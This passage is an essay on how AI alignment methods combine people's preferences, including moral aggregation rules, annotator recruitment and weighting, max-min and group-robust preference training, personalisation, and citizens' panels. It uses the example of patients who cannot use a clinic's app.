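Another approach is to weigh what would happen to each person instead of how each would vote. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, draw a related distinction between moral aggregation, which combines values, and social aggregation, which AI developers tend to use to handle disagreement between people. Philosophers have proposed several moral rules, which lead to different conclusions in this case.

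| Rule | Case for closing the phone line | Case for keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 million minutes | 100 × 10,000 = 1 million minutes | Close |
| Priority to the worse off, with their losses counting three times | 2 million | 3 million | Keep |
| Strongest individual complaint | 2 minutes | 10,000 minutes | Keep |

Anyone who adds up benefits would keep the line if each of the hundred patients lost more than the equivalent of 20,000 minutes. A year without a doctor could easily be that bad, since it could cost someone her life. The two minutes may also be worth less than they seem, because few people can do anything useful with them. Critics worry that enough tiny gains can outweigh any loss. With ten million patients, each of the hundred would have to lose the equivalent of 139 whole days to justify keeping the line under this rule.

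Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) examines the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The table assumes that the hundred are badly off and gives their losses three times the usual weight. Any weight above two would justify keeping the line, but the theory doesn't specify a weight. It gives extra weight to people who are badly off, whether or not they are digitally fluent. A wealthy man who can't use the assistant gets no extra weight, while an exhausted carer who saves two minutes does. If the weight keeps growing, eventually only the worst-off people count, which is the idea behind "max-min" training of AI models.

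T. M. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a technician named Jones trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as strong as his. By the same reasoning, the health service should keep the phone line, because no patient's two minutes matter as much as another patient's year without a doctor.

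This rule becomes harder to accept when the loss is moderate. Suppose closing a bank branch saved a million customers two minutes each but made one customer travel for an extra hour. Her complaint would still be the strongest, so the bank would have to keep the branch open, even though the others would lose more than 33,000 hours in total. Alex Voorhoeve, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), proposes a compromise in which small claims can be added together only if they are not trivial compared with the strongest claim against them. Two minutes are trivial compared with a year without a doctor, but perhaps not compared with an extra hour of travel. The Independent Review's evidence on UK banking suggests that delay and inconvenience are more common than complete loss of access, so the choice between these rules would often matter.

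Most patients know they will be fine if the line closes, while Cynthia knows that she won't be. A defender of closing it might compare the ordinary choice to drive to the shops, where people accept a small risk of terrible harm for convenience. That comparison would fit better if every patient had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of losing access. Each would then expect to lose one minute on average (10,000 ÷ 10,000) and gain two, and everyone might agree to the closure in advance. The risk is more even over a lifetime, since a fluent patient of 50 may have dementia at 85, but that gives her a selfish reason to keep the line open.

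### Cost and expensive tastes

The health service could introduce the assistant and keep the phone line. The million patients would still save their two minutes, and the objection to keeping the line would then be its cost. Suppose the line costs £500,000 a year, or £5,000 for each of the hundred patients who need it.

Whether that is too much depends on who would lose the money. Shared among a million patients, it comes to 50p each, and a complaint about losing 50p is trivial compared with one about going a year without a doctor. But if the money would otherwise pay for hip replacements, someone may spend another year in pain because it went to the phone line, and her complaint is serious too. Even Scanlon's rule might then favour closing the line. A manager who objects to the cost should therefore explain what else the money would buy.

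The hundred patients also have a stronger claim to a doctor than to a phone line. If only ten of them were left, the line would cost £50,000 per patient, and sending somebody to their homes would probably be cheaper.

Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection in *What Is Equality?* (1981). If society owed everyone equal satisfaction, it would have to give more money to people with a taste for champagne than to people happy with something cheaper. Dworkin thought that unfair, especially if the champagne drinkers had cultivated the taste deliberately. A bank might say the same about a customer who could easily use the app but enjoys talking to the cashier.

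The comparison with tastes fails for people who can't use the app. Dworkin himself treated disabilities differently from tastes, and a patient with dementia needs the telephone because of a disability.

The view that people should bear the cost of their own expensive tastes is more plausible for those who could learn to use digital services but don't want to. One reply is that their preference wasn't expensive when they formed it. A woman who opened her account in 1965 banked at a counter because everybody did, and counters became expensive per customer only after most other people had stopped using them. G. A. Cohen argued in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that people shouldn't have to bear the cost of expensive tastes they couldn't help acquiring. Defenders of Dworkin can answer that prices change for everyone, and that someone who loves trains has no right to a branch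 line that nobody else uses. That answer seems fair when the customer would only lose a chat with the cashier, but it is less convincing when the service is her only way to get her pension.

In practice, organisations also can't easily tell who is unable to use an app and who merely dislikes it. Suppose that of 100 people who phone, 60 can't use the app and 40 could. A screening test that is right nine times out of ten would turn away 36 of the 40, but also 6 of the 60. At £5 a call, the service would save £210 and leave six people without a doctor. Charging a small fee to phone would avoid the test, but people who can't use the app would have to pay it too.

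### When annotators have to be representative

Developers make Baum's three choices again when they recruit annotators. Whom they should recruit depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators are meant to play.

| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | Must they match the population? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | No |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | No, but they may need to be diverse |
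| Give evidence about what the public wants | Usually a cross-section of the public | Usually |
| Exercise authority | A random or representative group from the public | Yes |

Coyne calls a pool diverse if it covers a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if it roughly matches the make-up of the population. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether people without a smartphone could act on its assistant's answer. That is a question of fact, and ten people without smartphones could tell the clinic more about it than a thousand people who have them. It wouldn't matter if the pool were unrepresentative because those ten made up half of it.

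Coyne recommends using different groups of annotators for different questions instead of asking one group what is "helpful". For style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited, annotators can extend the designers' judgment, because there is no fact to discover and the company has some right to choose its product's voice. For offensiveness, annotators should supply evidence about what the community thinks. For political controversies, Coyne thinks a representative group should have authority.

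When a service is the only one available, leaving a phone number out of an answer can determine who gets an appointment, even though including it might look like a question of style because it makes the answer slightly longer. The clinic would need evidence about who would be stranded, and somebody would then have to judge whether that was acceptable. Reasonable people disagree about this, and the moral rules give different answers. Coyne thinks that either the designers' judgment or a representative group's authority can be appropriate for such questions, but that the group is the better choice for important decisions that call for democratic legitimacy.

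Annotators have authority only if they form a representative group and the designers agree to accept their decisions, including ones the designers dislike. Even then, majority rule may treat less fluent people unfairly. People who lose one vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win others, but less fluent annotators could lose on every question about technology. Coyne allows extra weight for minority groups when annotators have authority or supply evidence, but deciding how much is another moral choice.

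One clear advantage of relying on the designers' own judgment is that everyone knows whom to blame. Coyne warns about companies that present annotators as independent but keep control, for example by removing those who disagree with the researchers. Such a company can appear to share responsibility for harm while keeping most of the power.

A developer could also decide, without consulting a representative pool, that its assistant must always give patients a phone number. It could defend this by arguing that nobody should go without a doctor to save other people two minutes. It would still need some less fluent people to ring the number and find out whether they could get an appointment.

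## Correcting the training data and the way it is combined

A clinic that wants less digitally fluent people to try its phone number or rate its assistant's answers has to look for them offline.

### Recruiting annotators offline

A quota sets in advance how many annotators of each kind a developer will recruit. A developer recruiting through a website could fill a quota for people over 65 with digitally fluent people like Trevor and Maureen. So the quota has to be for less fluent people, and the developer has to recruit them by phone, by post or face to face.

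The task is simple enough to do without a screen. An interviewer can read out a question and two short answers over the phone, then ask which answer the person prefers and why. A paper form can show the answers side by side and come with a prepaid envelope. An interviewer at a surgery or library can also see whether the person can act on the answer they picked. None of these methods reaches everyone, since some people can't hear well enough for a phone call and others can't read a form.

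Some organisations already know which people to ask about their preferences. Denmark's authorities know who is exempt from Digital Post, and a GP surgery knows which patients always phone. A phone line could call back a sample of the people who hung up, which would include some of the people missing from the data.

Whether annotators answer on a screen or by phone can affect which response they choose. A long response that looks fine on a screen may be tiresome to listen to, and some people will try to please the interviewer. If only less fluent annotators answered by phone, the developer couldn't tell the effect of fluency from the effect of the phone. Interviewing some fluent annotators by phone in the same way would separate the two.

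All this costs more than a website, and even Community Alignment's online annotators cost Meta at least $28 an hour. Suppose, with invented prices, that an online annotator costs £20 and a home interview costs £100. A thousand online annotators would cost £20,000, and replacing 230 of them with home interviews would raise the total to £38,400. A large AI company could easily afford the difference, but a single surgery would probably have to share the cost with others.

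Interviews help include people who are missing from the training data. They also help prevent misreadings of what people want, because an interviewer can ask for reasons and notice mistakes. But they don't stop less fluent people from being outvoted, which the clinic found could happen even when its annotators matched its patients.

### Weighting the annotators a developer already has

A cheaper remedy is post-stratification, which weights respondents so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. The analyst divides people into groups, finds the average within each group, and combines the averages:

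estimate = sum over groups of (share of population × average in the data)

This is the same as weighting each person by her group's share of the population divided by its share of the data, which is 1 divided by the representation ratio.

Suppose people over 65 are 7% of 1,000 annotators and 23% of adults. Each older annotator gets a weight of 23/7, or about 3.3, and each of the others gets 77/93, or about 0.83. The older group now counts for 23% of the total, but its 23% still rests on only 70 people, so the result is less reliable. A formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how much less:

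effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 1,393, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,393, or about 718. The weighted result is roughly as precise as an unweighted result from 718 annotators.

That would be a reasonable trade-off if the 70 older annotators resembled other older people. Post-stratification assumes that, within a group, whether someone responds is unrelated to what their response would be. Morandi and Viswanathan state this assumption for chatbot feedback grouped by topic. For age groups, it means that over-65s who rate chatbots online must want the same things as over-65s who don't.

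The clinic's two answers show what happens when they don't. As before, 70% of fluent people and 10% of less fluent people prefer answer A, the app, to answer B, the phone call. Suppose all 1,000 annotators are fluent, and so is everyone under 65, but 38% of over-65s are less fluent, which is the combined share of Age UK's two excluded groups. Then 64.8% of adults prefer A, but the share in the data is 70% both before and after weighting. Weighting loses as much precision as dropping 282 annotators would, and it corrects nothing because it counts fluent older people in place of less fluent ones. Checking the age profile of the weighted data wouldn't reveal the error, because that profile would match the population's.

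The clinic would have to record fluency itself. It could ask each annotator which everyday tasks she can do online without help, how often she goes online, and whether she has recently given up on an online form. It should also note whether she answered on a screen, on paper or by phone, and who entered her answers. To calculate weights, it needs the same information about the whole population, so it should copy its questions from a survey that reaches people offline, such as the telephone survey behind the Lloyds figures on digital skills.

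Even correct weights can't make up for having very few annotators from a group. If less fluent people are 23% of the population but only 5 of the 1,000 annotators, each of the five gets a weight of 46. The effective sample size falls to about 89, and one mistaken answer from any of the five moves the overall result by 4.6 percentage points. Statisticians often handle small groups with multilevel regression and post-stratification, which stabilises a group's estimate by pulling it towards the overall average. If the five want a phone number and most other annotators prefer an app, this method pulls the group's estimate towards the app.

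### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Weighting groups by size can't settle a real disagreement between them. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) simulated two groups of equal size with different preferences. Weighting by size changed nothing because the groups were already balanced. To help people who are outvoted, a developer has to change the rule for combining preferences.

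The smallest change is to keep disagreement in the data. When Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority verdict. For the clinic, though, keeping every choice still leaves A ahead by 56.2% to 43.8%.

Jury learning goes further by modelling each annotator separately and letting the designer decide how much each group counts, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) explains. A jury of twelve with three less fluent members would favour the app by 55% to 45%, while one with six would favour the phone by 60% to 40%. The designer largely determines the verdict by choosing the jury, but does so openly.

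Max-min training removes group size from the calculation. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model for each group and then look for the assistant that does best by whichever group it serves worst:

maximise over π: [lowest group average of r_u] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the assistant's set of answer probabilities, r_u is the score from group u's reward model, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and trains the assistant to raise that score.

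In the clinic, fluent annotators' choices imply a gap of 0.85 in favour of A, and less fluent annotators' choices imply a gap of 2.20 in favour of B. People's choices reveal only the gap between two answers, not where either group's zero should be. Max-min compares the groups' scores with each other, so its result depends heavily on where the developer sets each zero.

| Answer that scores zero in each group | How often the assistant gives A (app) | How often it gives B (phone) |
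|---|---|---|
| The one the group likes less | 72% | 28% |
| Halfway between the two | 50% | 50% |
| The one the group prefers | 28% | 72% |

If zero is set at the preferred answer, the rule evens out the two groups' losses. That seems the best choice for a service people can't do without, but it is a moral judgement that could easily end up hidden in a line of code. Annotators' mistakes also still do harm. If less fluent annotators press the wrong button 20% of the time, their gap shrinks to 1.05, and the share of phone answers in the last row falls from 72% to 55%.

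Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted only 42% of the minority's choices correctly, which is worse than chance. Max-min training did much better for the minority than standard training on this unbalanced data, but the max-min model appears to have learned from equal numbers of each group. Compared with a standard model that also had equal numbers, its win rate was 2 to 8 percentage points higher for one group and 1 to 2 points higher for the other. The test used only 50 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

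A very small group is harder to help because there is little data to train its reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that max-min training needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the two groups close to parity. They proposed learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and using each group's own data only for what sets it apart. In one test, a simulated majority wanted short solutions to maths problems and a minority wanted patient, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained with the true preferences scored 0.415.

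| Minority share of the data | Max-min | Shared learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared learning was better for the smallest minorities and slightly worse for larger ones, but the figures are probably noisy, because max-min did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. Shared learning should help where less fluent people want what everyone wants, such as a correct answer. It can't detect their need for a phone number unless enough of them have said they need one.

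Ramesh and colleagues' own method, group-robust preference optimisation, protects the group whose choices the model predicts worst. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model:

minimise over π: [highest group loss L_g(π)]

The loss L_g is large when the model gives a low probability to the choices that group g made. Training gives more weight to groups with higher losses. If the clinic's assistant has to treat all patients alike, this rule produces an even split between A and B. It would do so for any two groups with opposite majorities, whatever the size of those majorities.

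The loss to the majority is easy to calculate. The last row of this table is for an assistant that knows which group each patient belongs to.

| Rule, with less fluent people at 23% of annotators | Fluent patients who get the answer they prefer | Less fluent patients who do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67% | 16% |
| Group-robust, same treatment for all | 50% | 50% |
| Max-min, zero at the preferred answer | 41% | 68% |
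| Separate treatment for each group | 70% | 90% |

The clinic could add answer C, which gives both the app instructions and the phone number, to avoid an assistant that chooses between A and B almost at random. Judging by the win rates in the earlier three-way comparison, always giving C would suit both groups better than any mixture of A and B. A fairer rule is much more useful when the candidate answers include a good compromise.

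Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt so that the model can treat groups differently. On survey questions from five countries, their method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps. They acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance the two. A group's loss can also be high simply because its members disagree more. Fluent annotators, who split 70 to 30, are harder to predict than less fluent ones, who split 90 to 10. Once the model knew the groups, its loss would therefore be higher for the fluent group, and the algorithm would shift weight to the people the model already served well.

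Both methods depend on knowing who belongs to which group. When nobody has recorded this, Chakraborty and colleagues sort annotators by their choices. They start with several reward models, assign each annotator to the one that predicts her choices best, refit the models, and repeat. With 60 simulated annotators in two equal groups, this put every one in the right group after four rounds. Real data would have to show which choices came from the same annotator, and Anthropic's public dataset does not. The groups might also reflect a taste for chatty answers rather than fluency. A few phone interviews with people from each group would show whether they differ in fluency.

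### Modelling the spread of preferences

Another approach needs no groups at all. The method that gives *Distributional Preference Learning* its name estimates a range of scores for each answer, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Φ uses the normal (bell-shaped) curve to turn the result into a probability. A large σ is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who is judging, changes how good the answer is. A cautious developer can train the assistant to favour answers that score well even near the bottom of their range, for example by maximising μ − 2.33σ, the level that 99% of an answer's scores exceed.

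Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. On prompts designed to get round its safety training, the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time with standard training and 13.4% with the best cautious version. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They did not test whether the method protects a minority of people. *DARC* (2026) applies a similar score, which combines the average with the spread, when a model answers.

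Caution could backfire in the earlier clinic example, where getting the preferred answer was worth 10 points to a less fluent person who needed the phone number and 1 point to everyone else. When 7% of people are less fluent, the phone answer has a higher average than the app (0.91 against 0.66) but a much wider spread (2.40 against 0.47), because a few people gain so much from it. The cautious rule would therefore pick the app. If the clinic instead counted the same points as losses for people who don't get the answer they prefer, people's choices would be the same, but the app would have the wide spread and the rule would pick the phone.

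The published method avoids this problem by assuming that scores for different answers vary independently. That assumption is wrong here because the people who most need the phone number are the ones who can't use the app. The estimated spread is more useful as a warning sign. If answers that recommend the app have an unusually wide range of scores, the clinic should find out who dislikes them.

### Personalisation

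If every patient could have her own answer, nobody would have to be outvoted. In personalised training, each user u has her own scores, and the ideal assistant follows the same formula as before, one person at a time:

π(a | u) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r_u(a) / β)

Trevor would get the app and Cynthia the phone number, provided that the assistant knew which of them it was dealing with.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, take a middle course, tailoring answers to groups that can overlap. A patient may be over 80 and good with a smartphone, so a separate model for each group would give her two conflicting answers. They measure success by distortion, which is the satisfaction a group could get from the best fixed mix of answers divided by what it actually gets. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison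 per person for training, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that treated everybody alike. The worst-served group therefore got about 93% of the satisfaction available from the best fixed mix, up from 78%.

Every group in the test did better, including the majority. But the method requires data on which group each person belongs to, both in training and in use, and it learns more slowly about small groups. If annotators are a random sample of the population, it takes ten times as many of them to learn about a group that makes up 1% of the population as it does to learn equally well about one that makes up 10%.

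Results elsewhere are mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) reports that personalised methods do better in some studies, while in others ordinary methods often match or beat them. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models with simulated users for whom the models had no history. In 29% of cases, a simple attempt to personalise the answer suited the user less than a generic answer.

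Less fluent people are likely to have little or no history, though some newer methods can work with very little. In one test in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), a system with a single past record of each user was right 80.6% of the time, against 79.3% for an earlier method. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) gives extra weight in training to users whose preferences are hard to learn. But Cynthia has no records of her own, and a system trained on her nephew's would send her to the app with high confidence.

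It is also hard to tell whether personalisation has worked. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings, and that even trained annotators agreed with each other only moderately. It concludes that ideally the user herself should judge the answers.

The clinic could ask patients whether they would rather phone or use the app, and record their answers. A patient who never reaches the assistant can't answer, so the clinic also has to print the phone number on the appointment letter. A record that someone struggles online would be valuable to a fraudster, which is a reason to store only the preference, or to offer everyone both options and keep no record.

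### Can a language model stand in for older respondents?

Interviews are slow and expensive, so it is tempting to describe Cynthia to a language model and ask which answer she would choose. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a mixture of simulated and human answers. An AI model predicts everyone's choices from short profiles, and the developer spends a limited budget on asking some people directly. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so their method decides whom to ask by estimating the value of each question:

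value of asking ≈ expected error × priority × (current accuracy + 0.5)⁻⁶

The last factor favours people whose answers the model predicts badly. If the accuracy score is 0.6 for one person and 0.9 for another, asking the first is worth about four times as much, other things being equal. The developer can also give a chosen group higher priority. When 20% of the comparisons had real answers and the rest had simulated ones, the trained model closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on only simulated answers and training on only real ones.

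However, the "real" answers in that training test were synthetic, and the priority group was a random tenth of the profiles. The method may also overlook less fluent people. A person's true choice is unknown until they are asked, so the method estimates the model's error by comparing its prediction with those of three other AI models. Suppose all four predict a 90% chance that Cynthia would choose the app, when there is a 90% chance that she would choose the phone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated error is 0.09 and the true error is 0.73, so Cynthia would be near the bottom of the list of people to ask. Models that have learned from similar text could well share such a mistake, because people who don't go online write little of that text.

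There is little evidence on how accurately models simulate older people. Ding and colleagues grouped people by region. Liu and colleagues looked at age and found that telling a model to answer as someone of a certain age didn't help in most subject areas. Even an accuracy figure for over-65s would not be enough, because a model could predict some of them well and others badly.

A developer can check a simulation by interviewing a sample of less fluent people offline and comparing their answers with the predictions. If the two agree closely, the simulation could help to choose which answers to test next. The interviews can also correct it:

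corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among those interviewed

Suppose the simulation predicts that 60% of less fluent patients would choose the app, both overall and among the 200 the clinic interviews. If only 10% of those 200 choose it, the corrected estimate is 10%, which the clinic could have got from the interviews alone.

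## Panels, spokespeople and helpers who speak for less fluent users

Most less fluent people will never be interviewed like the 200 patients at the clinic, but a panel of citizens, a charity, or the relative who does their banking may speak for them. These representatives can raise questions that would not emerge from any dataset, including whether a clinic needs an AI assistant at all. They can also misjudge what people want, and organisations can ignore them. How much they help depends on how they got the role, whom they answer to, and whether anyone has to act on what they say.

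### Choosing a panel by lot

Some governments fill advisory panels by lot, so that nobody can campaign or pay for a seat. In 2026 the British government planned one to advise on a national digital identity scheme. According to the UK government's *People's Panel on Digital ID*, the non-profit Sortition Foundation would post invitations to thousands of households chosen at random by postcode. From those who volunteered, it would select up to 120 people who together resembled the UK population in demographics and attitudes, a method statisticians call stratification. The panel would then hold seven workshops, some online and some in person, to hear experts, question officials and agree on recommendations.

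A letter can reach someone who has never been online, but only people who reply can join the panel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organisers write to 10,000 adults, 23% of whom are less fluent, and that 5% of fluent people reply but only 1% of less fluent people do. The organisers then have 385 fluent volunteers and 23 less fluent ones. If they ignore fluency when they select a panel of 120, about seven members will be less fluent, when 28 would match their share of the adults invited. If the organisers try to match that share, they will still be five short after choosing every less fluent volunteer, and would have to send more letters or knock on doors.

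Organisers of such panels usually pay members for their time and cover their travel. Less fluent members may also need a phone number to reply to the invitation, printed papers, and help setting up a borrowed tablet if any workshops are online.

The British government recognised that some people couldn't join its panel or wouldn't feel comfortable there. It planned separate sessions for "seldom heard voices" before the workshops, and intended the panel to hear views from those sessions. This is better than leaving these people out, but someone who speaks only at a separate session can't object when the panel gives up her point in a compromise.

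### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. An AI model, rather than a human annotator, compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written list of principles, known as a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the American public to write one in 2023.

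A survey company recruited 1,002 adults online, aiming to match the population by age, gender, income and region. But the researchers admitted only those who said they had both discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. They added this screen because people in pilots without it were confused and submitted off-topic statements, and attempts to explain the subject hadn't solved the problem.

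Huang and colleagues screened for participants who had both read about AI and talked about it. They expected the screen to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT or used it. But that is a much easier test to pass, so the screen probably favoured fluent people of every age. They did not compare older and younger participants' votes, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. For communities with little experience of AI, they recommend more teaching and more time for discussion, which would be fairer to less fluent people than a screen.

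Participants used a website called Polis to vote on short statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. After voting on at least 30, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed, or in some cases reworded, statements that were duplicates, irrelevant, offensive or impossible to understand, leaving 275.

Polis then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

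score = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. If 95% of one group agreed with a statement but only 40% of another did, it would score 0.38 and fail, however small the second group was. This scoring protects a minority better than a simple majority vote would, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

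But it protects only minorities that the software can detect. Suppose 5% of each group can't use apps and reject the statement "The AI should recommend the quickest online route", and everybody else agrees with it. The score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the statement passes easily. Polis would treat less fluent people as a group only if they voted differently from others on many statements.

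About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff wrote. The public emphasized accessibility more, asking for answers that were easy to understand and for an AI that adapted to people with disabilities. So people who are comfortable with technology may still speak up for those who aren't. But they may not know what to ask for, and might ask for larger type when a less fluent person needs a phone number.

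The researchers measured the effect by training two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account, adds that the improvement was especially large for disability and physical appearance. The two models did about equally well on language and maths, and people found them about equally helpful. Oddly, the public model's answers to political polls were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to answer more often.

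The accessibility principle may have reduced the bias about disability, but none of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows any particular principle. The public's rules also replaced only part of the training. Both models learned what counts as helpful from the same human feedback, so annotators would still have had much of the influence over whether an answer mentioned a phone line.

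Participants were told in their instructions that the researchers would use their rules to "directly instruct" a chatbot. The researchers used the rules in the small test model, but Claude itself kept the constitution written by staff. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, according to their model card. One of the public's ideas therefore reached a widely used product, but only because the company chose it, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

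### Panels that met offline

Other panels on AI and digital services have relied less on the internet.

| Exercise | Who took part | How the organisers found them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults familiar with AI | Online survey company | Voted on a website |
| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people, with an emphasis on those up to 24 | Lottery | Met for three weekends in Brussels |
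| Swiss assembly on AI, 2025 | Residents of French-speaking Switzerland aged 16 or over | Random addresses from the national statistics office | Deliberated and made proposals |
| UK panel on digital ID, 2026 | Up to 120 people | Letters to random households | Seven workshops, online and in person |

The statistics office supplied 7,000 addresses, balanced by age and sex, for the Swiss assembly, according to the EPFL AI Center, the university research centre behind the assembly. An official address list is a good starting point for finding less fluent people because it includes them whether or not they go online. But people who agree to spend days discussing AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours are.

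The Belgian organisers wanted a panel as representative of the country as possible, but with an emphasis on people up to 24, according to OIDP's *beEU Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. This is defensible because young people will live with AI for longest. But giving them extra seats leaves fewer for people such as 85-year-olds, who have to deal with today's services.

None of these panels could make a government do anything. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, said that its panel's vision would "inspire" the European Commission and the Belgian government. Britain's panel was to make recommendations to help shape the next steps on digital identity, but in July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, abandoned its digital ID scheme. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reports that the money saved would go towards lower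 electricity bills, and that nearly 3 million people had signed a parliamentary petition against the scheme. The petition probably had more influence than 120 people in a workshop, but signing it required an email address, so David, who has none, couldn't have signed it.

Companies can also ask the public directly. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 36% put helping people with disabilities among their top three hopes for AI. A poll of that size can measure opinion much more precisely than a panel can, but respondents can't question the company or suggest an option it has overlooked.

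A permanent panel could at least ask what had become of its last recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that calls for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Such an assembly would address a widespread complaint. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

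### Charities and commissioners

The political theorist Michael Saward argues in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that representation often begins when someone claims to an audience that they stand for a group. The group may then accept or reject the claim. Age UK makes such a claim when it lobbies ministers on behalf of older people, who did not elect it, and a bank makes one when it tells a regulator that its customers prefer the app. People who are offline are less likely to hear about either claim and will find it harder to object.

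Politicians can make the same kind of claim without noticing. Age UK suspects that policymakers overestimate how many older people are comfortable online because they are thinking of their own relatives, who are usually well off.

Jane Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) answers its title question with "a contingent 'yes'". Shared experience matters most, she argues, when members of a group don't trust outsiders enough to talk to them freely, and when the group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that the issue is too new for anyone to have worked out what they are. She also warns that choosing people for a shared trait can suggest that everyone with that trait thinks alike, and that voters may watch a representative less closely because she resembles them.

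A campaigner who does all her own banking on a phone can argue perfectly well about bank branch closures, because the issue is familiar. An AI system that answers a benefits office's phone line is new, so she might ask whether it understands older voices but never think to ask whether callers realise they can interrupt it. Someone who dreads automated phone lines would probably run into that problem on her first call.

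Charity staff are almost certainly more fluent than the least fluent people they speak for, because office jobs require it, and volunteering can too. Elizabeth was an ambassador for her charity, and staff liked her to speak to audiences because she drew people in. She couldn't work the charity's newer systems, and it was losing the kind of representative Mansbridge had in mind. Others remain, such as Arvind, a long-standing campaigner with Age UK who won't bank online for fear that someone will steal his information.

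Even a well-informed charity that advises a company may have little power. Age UK sits on an advisory group for BT, the British phone company, which is moving customers from copper landlines to phone services that run over the internet. The charity thinks phone companies were too optimistic about how easily they could switch vulnerable people, some of whom wear alarms that rely on a landline. Two alarm users died in 2023 in cases linked to the switchover. The government and the companies then privately agreed on safeguards, which Age UK thinks don't go far enough. Engineers found a way to switch people without their having to do anything, but only after the programme had begun, and it will last only five years.

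Outside pressure can work better. In 2009 the Payments Council, which then set strategy for UK payments, announced a plan to abolish cheques by 2018. Age UK and other charities campaigned against it, a parliamentary committee took up the issue, and the council dropped the plan in 2011. The council had no duty to obey Age UK, but Age UK and Parliament together were much harder to ignore.

Wales also has a public official for this purpose, the Older People's Commissioner, whose office was created by a 2006 law. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who, unlike a charity, can issue guidance that public bodies must take into account. A council can still decide to close its counter after considering that guidance.

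Spokespeople also need a way to find out what less fluent people think. The commissioner's review of digital ageism drew on 64 publications rather than new interviews. In *Generational AI*, a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, Thompson (2024) names the exclusion of older adults from AI design and feedback as a major barrier. Thompson consulted leaders in AI and ageing but kept their organisations confidential, so readers can't tell whether any of them had asked people who are offline. Age UK's *Digital Done Right* is easier to check because it quotes several people who never go online.

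### Designing services with older people

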